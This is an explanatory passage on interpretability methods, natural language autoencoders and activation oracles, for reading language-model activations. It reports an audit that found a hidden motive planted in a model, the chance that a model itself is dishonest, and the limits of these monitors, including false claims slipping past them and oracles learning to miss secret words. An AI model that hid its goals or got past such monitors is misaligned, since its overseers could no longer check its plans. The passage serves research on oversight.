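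*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the AI company Anthropic that relies less on known answers. One network learns to describe an activation in English, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. The networks have no evaluator to imitate in the main stage of training, an advantage the method shares with a fixed readout. However, both networks first learn from summaries of the text the model has just read, and a penalty keeps the descriptions close to the style of those summaries.

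Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which automated auditors looked for a hidden motive that researchers had planted in a model. The auditors found it 12 to 15 per cent of the time with this method and less than 3 per cent without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to the method's unprompted descriptions than to an oracle's answers, because a question can suggest a plausible answer. They also think the descriptions may be honest even when the model would not be.

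These descriptions can still be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to rebuild an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that, with the standard training method, the descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details.

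Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how precise the descriptions are, using the network that rebuilds activations as the judge. True accounts of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent accounts with one false claim, they won only 60.2 per cent of the time in 35 cases, which is not reliably better than guessing. People could check all the false claims against the conversation, so claims about a model's plans might be harder still. This matters for the swapped diamond, because "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "a replica is on the pedestal" also differ in a single claim. An object variable with a fixed number would separate them, provided the predictor had registered the swap.

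A trained reader can also learn to ignore what people want it to find. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied models that each had a secret word. In one setting, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret word named it only 35 per cent of the time, although a simple probe could still find the word inside them. A fixed object readout learns nothing from the system it reads, so it cannot develop this kind of blind spot, though its designers may have left things out.

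Both language methods start from a copy of the model they read, so they need a model that can already write, which a predictor trained only on video cannot do. If a system could handle both language and video, its developers could ask a language reader whether anyone will swap the diamond and check the answer against the path of object 7. They should reject any plan for which the two disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, since both answers might come from the same predicted footage.
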